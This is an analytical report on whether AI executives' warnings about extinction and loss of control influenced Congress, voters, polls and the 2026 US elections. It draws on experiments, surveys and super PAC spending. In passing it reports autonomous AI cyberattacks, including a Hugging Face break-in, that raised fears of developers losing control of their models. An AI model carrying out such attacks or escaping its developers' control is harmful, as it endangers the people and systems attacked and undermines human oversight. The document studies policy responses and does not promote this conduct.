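China is the hardest problem for both Amodei's plan and Bessent's advice. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. If the best Chinese companies are still only about six months behind, as Hassabis estimated in January, a slowdown confined to the democracies would use up their lead well before two years were over. Amodei claims that the democracies can pace development without sacrificing their lead, and he relies on restricting China's access to chips to achieve this. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei asked Congress for three measures, known as Match,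 AI Overwatch and Chip Security. If the restrictions work, China falls further behind and the democracies have time to be careful. Otherwise, the slowdown depends on an agreement with Beijing that Trump has said he does not want.

Bessent and Amodei both think the United States must stay ahead and the companies should be more careful, but they disagree about who has to act first. Bessent wants the companies to slow down without new rules. Amodei says the larger slowdown needs the government, because competitors who arranged it privately might be breaking the law. Amodei has the better argument on this point, since only Congress or the administration can give the companies legal permission to slow down together. By early December neither had done so.

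## Whether the warnings change laws, votes or public opinion

By early December 2026, AI executives had been warning Congress for more than three years, and Congress had not passed a law to restrain the most powerful models. But a warning can matter without producing a federal law. It might put on the agenda a danger that legislators would otherwise have ignored, change a legislator's position, give arguments to one who was already convinced, or change what voters think.

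| Possible effect | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Legislators pay more attention to a danger | More hearings, bills and speeches about it after a warning, with no incident or product launch in the same weeks |
| A legislator changes position | A vote or statement on the other side beforehand, and a credible account of why the warning mattered |
| A convinced legislator gains arguments | The same position before and after the quotation, and colleagues who take up the argument |
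| Public opinion changes | An experiment that shows the warning to people chosen at random and compares them with people who did not see it |

Researchers know most about public opinion, because they can recruit thousands of people for an experiment. They can't assign warnings to senators at random.

### What a quotation shows about the legislator who uses it

Legislators usually quote executives to strengthen the case for something they already believe. When Sanders cited Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, Common Dreams described the senator as one of the few members of Congress to "consistently sound the alarm" about AI. He had already announced his ban on superintelligence, so Coxon's warning can't be the reason for it. Ted Cruz likewise wanted to remove regulations before Altman testified to his committee in 2025.

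Executives' warnings may still make the argument for regulation more persuasive to other people. ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, tells readers of its website that "even the CEOs of AI companies" say superintelligence could cause extinction. The group says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, and has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. These figures don't measure how many officials changed their minds.

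Legislators rarely say that a warning changed their mind, but some came close at the June 2025 House hearing on competition with China. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, as telling the advocate Mark Beall that his testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", though Johnson was guessing about his colleagues. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, told Beall that his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence is one of the largest existential threats. But members often compliment witnesses, and neither remark was addressed to Anthropic's Jack Clark.

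Richard Blumenthal is a more promising case. He sounded more worried about extinction in July 2023 than in May, and the Center for AI Safety released its statement in between. The timing is consistent with the statement having changed his mind, but hundreds of researchers signed it alongside the executives, and Blumenthal had also talked privately with Altman. Even Blumenthal may not know which of these influenced him.

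### How many members of Congress talk about it

Nobody appears to have published a count over time of how often members of Congress mention extinction, loss of control or superintelligence. The nearest substitute is *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blogger's review from January 2026. The blogger used one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to look up every member's public statements on AI, and another, GPT-4o, to score how seriously each member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), how worried they were about existential risk, and how much they thought about China.

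Claude found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members, from both parties, seemed to take AGI seriously. The published list names 21 and describes seven of them, six Republicans and a Democrat, as worried mainly about losing a race to China. These seven seem to agree with the executives about how powerful AI will become, but that belief makes them want to build it faster. Convincing a legislator that AGI is near may therefore lead them to vote for faster development instead of safety.

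Three of the members most concerned about safety have some technical training and didn't need an executive to explain the danger to them. Bill Foster of Illinois worked on neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu of California has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer of Virginia is studying for a master's degree in machine learning. Beyer seems to have become worried despite what he was hearing from the industry. He complained that many people in it dismissed the danger, and said he did not want to be "calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously".

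The blogger called the scoring noisy and found at least one small error when checking many of the quotations. Tokuda's place on the list rests on very few statements. More importantly, the review describes Congress at one moment, so it can't show whether members became more worried after a warning. A commenter who works in policy added that a politician can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

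Researchers could get a better count by searching the Congressional Record and hearing transcripts for the same terms in every month since 2022, and recording whether each member cited an executive, a scientist or an incident. This would take little work and would settle some questions that people now argue about from anecdotes.

### What else happened at the same time

Even a sharp rise in mentions would be hard to attribute to any one cause. Suppose members of Congress spoke about loss of control 20 times in August 2026 and 60 times in September, when Amodei called for a slowdown. That month, Coxon also resigned, Sanders and Casar released their bill, and candidates were campaigning for the November elections. News of the Hugging Face break-in was also still recent.

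Many people in Washington gave the break-ins most of the credit for Congress's attention to AI. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) linked the new proposals to fears, after the break-ins, that developers were losing control of their models. The House Democrats' August letter, published by Rep. Casar's office, said the incidents might be "the canary in the coal mine". An AI safety advocate's essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, instead credited Anthropic's product Fable 5, which it said "cracked open a brief window of attention". The advocate thought policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks.

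The break-in also helped prompt the September warning, since Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown. If an incident alarms both an executive and a senator, the senator may act soon after the executive speaks without having been influenced by him. To separate the effect of a warning from the effect of an incident, a researcher would need to find warnings that came in weeks without an alarming incident and see whether Congress reacted to them.

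The effect of the warnings is also hard to isolate because jobs and electricity prices give legislators a reason to oppose AI companies whatever the executives say. In his Wall Street Journal article, Sanders cited Musk's prediction about jobs along with electricity bills, deepfakes and teenagers' use of AI companions. Any of these might have persuaded a reader to support a moratorium.

### An earlier case: privacy

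Technology executives often testified about privacy before they began testifying about AI. Leach draws on Waldman's research into what industry executives told the Senate Commerce Committee from 2015 to 2020. At every one of more than fifteen hearings, they described privacy as personal control, which people exercise by choosing what to disclose, when and to whom. On this view, a company that asks for consent has respected privacy, however much data it then collects.

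Congress passed no general privacy law in those years, but Waldman also found that the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal privacy regulator, often deferred to the industry's own practices in its reports and guidance. The executives may therefore have influenced officials' views of what a privacy rule should contain more than they influenced whether Congress passed one. But officials might have favoured consent anyway, just as a senator who quotes an executive might already have held the same view.

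The comparison is imperfect because AI executives have been warning of a danger, whereas the privacy executives were defending a business. It still suggests looking for influence in the content of laws as well as in their number. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are built around the safety plans that several companies had already devised for themselves. That is stronger evidence of the industry's influence on law than any quotation in a speech, but the influence came more from the companies' practices than from their leaders' warnings.

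### Experiments on extinction warnings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

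Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All of them then rated various risks.

The headlines about extinction made participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. This is equivalent to about one in four participants moving up one point. The effect is clear but modest, even though participants gave their ratings right after reading.

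Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested. In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. People who had just read about extinction still thought it less likely than immediate harms.

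The experiments are good evidence that warnings about extinction do not push other worries out of people's minds. They are weaker evidence about Congress, where subjects compete for hearing time. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the experiments do not settle whether such warnings affect funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

People may also believe a warning and do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages drawn at random from a set of 18 and picked the most and least compelling. Of the six themes, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages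 about extinction came last overall, but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against one another, so the message that comes last might still persuade many people. It also relies on people's predictions of their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they later signed anything. But Trippenbach and colleagues had no wish for the extinction message to perform poorly. They want the public to mobilise against AI's dangers, and they write that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act.

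The ranking may help explain why Sanders so often begins with jobs. But in focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people seldom connected the threat to their own jobs with political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Whether it matters who gives the warning

Hoes and Gilardi varied what people read about AI but not who was speaking. No published experiment seems to have compared how people respond to the same AI warning from an executive, a scientist and a politician. This is a serious gap, because legislators quote executives on the assumption that the speaker matters.

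Research in other fields is mixed on how much the speaker matters. The studies of newspaper endorsements and of the "death panels" rumour found that speakers are more persuasive when they go against their own side. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that the speaker hardly mattered. They gave 2,142 Americans a text about AI's environmental benefits or harms, from either a scientist or a journalist, and gave a control group no text. On a scale from -100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 28 points when it was from a scientist and by 30 when it was from a journalist.

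But neither speaker had anything to lose. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so readers had little reason to trust one speaker more than the other. Comparing an oil executive with an environmental campaigner would have better tested whether a statement is more persuasive when it goes against the speaker's interest.

Brodeur and colleagues' other results give reason to doubt that a frightening message will produce a law. The negative text changed beliefs by about 29 points overall, but it raised support for regulating AI companies by only about 5 points on a scale of the same length. Many people already supported regulation before reading anything.

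*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) comes closest to testing whether the executives themselves persuade people. In July 2026 Engagious, a message-testing firm, played groups of liberals and conservatives a script arguing that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about it. As they listened, participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

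For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of. It reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and said that many people were horrified. This fits the view that an incident is better evidence of danger than an executive's opinion, but Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random or report how many took part. It had also changed the script in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, and any of these changes might have made the August script more convincing.

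The July groups also supported specific rules, such as a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A legislator who wants those rules may not need to persuade voters that AI could kill everyone.

A proper experiment would give everyone the same warning, attribute it to a different speaker in each group, and ask the questions again a month later. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two groups takes about 16 × (s/d)² people in each, where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers and *d* is the difference to be detected. If *s* is 1 point, about 200 people per group is enough to detect an effect of 0.28 points, the size Hoes and Gilardi found in their first study. The difference between two speakers is probably smaller than the effect of the warning itself. If it is 0.1 points, the experiment needs 1,600 people per group, or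 4,800 to compare an executive, a scientist and a politician as speakers. Hoes and Gilardi recruited that many for their third study alone, so the cost is not prohibitive.

### What the polls say about regulation and trust

Pollsters have asked several groups whether they agree with the 2023 extinction statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, compared with about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. In another survey, described in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 percent of Americans agreed and 26 percent disagreed. The most common reason people gave for disagreeing was that other problems, such as climate change, were more important.

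These polls show that many people agree with the statement the executives signed, but not that the executives persuaded them. Nobody had asked the question before the statement came out, so there are no earlier answers to compare, and respondents can agree that something should be "a global priority" without giving anything up. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in five countries, asked in June 2025 to rank problems, placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

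In both 2023 and 2025, about 60 percent of people polled said they were concerned about losing control of AI, according to Trippenbach and colleagues, who found no strong evidence of an increase in between. They also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the extinction statement and the open letter calling for a pause. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. So the first two years of executives' warnings don't seem to have made the public much more afraid of catastrophe, although concern might have fallen without them.

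By 2026 most Americans wanted more regulation, with 74 percent telling Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Sanders also cites findings that 55 percent thought AI would do more harm than good and 70 percent thought it would lead to fewer jobs. Only 5 percent thought the people and organisations leading AI's development represented their interests.

Other surveys also found distrust, though less of it. The June 2025 survey covered about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In it, 42 percent said AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent said they did. In an October 2025 survey of American adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a fifth trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Others trusted sources such as university researchers and independent technology journalists.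 People who knew more about AI were more likely to want strong regulation, while those who knew less were more likely to rely on the companies for guidance.

Distrust of AI executives can lead people to support regulation even if they don't believe the warnings. Someone who thinks Altman is exaggerating to attract investors may want his company regulated for that reason. Public support for regulation is therefore a poor measure of how persuasive the warnings are.

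### The 2026 elections

AI executives and investors took part in the November 2026 congressional elections mainly as donors. They gave to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by mid-July (WYSU, 2026). By the end of the campaign, they had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), most of it before November (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

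The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network supports candidates from both parties. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wrote in March that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies.

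No one has published a count of campaign advertisements that quoted an executive's warning, and there is no evidence that any did. Leading the Future, a committee that wanted light regulation, targeted the supporters of Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. According to Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*, the committee linked Bores to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" It then called for "one smart national policy". The committee evidently thought that voters wanted to hear about safety.

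People who shared the executives' fears also paid for advertising. ArcaMax reported that a smaller super PAC, Dream NYC, had spent more than $1.7 million to support Bores. Its main backers were two AI safety workers, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, although Public First spent about $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the loss is not clear evidence that voters rejected the RAISE Act.

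In November, Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, more than it spent on any other competitive race. On the same day, Stan reported, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Totals that combine AI with cryptocurrency are less informative. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side the two industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, but about $170 million of the $250 million total came from cryptocurrency committees. The committees' own success rates are even less useful because they include races their candidates were already favoured to win. The main cryptocurrency super PAC claimed to have backed the winner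 in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

The defeats of candidates backed by the AI networks are hard to interpret because Democrats did well overall and won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributed the Democrats' success partly to opposition to data centers. However, most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost, including those backed by Public First, the network that wants stronger safeguards. If voters had been punishing only opponents of regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's, and nobody has shown that they did.

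The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think, because people voted on AI data centers directly, though they can oppose a data center because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills without having heard of Amodei. In September, Edelson described fears about AI's dangers as a burning issue in the campaign. But Andrews, who won, seems to have expected data centers to matter more to voters than extinction, judging by her nickname for her opponent.

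Politicians may still draw their own lessons from the results, whatever caused them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by late October the AI committees were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Legislators who agree with him may be less afraid of the industry's money when they next vote on a bill.
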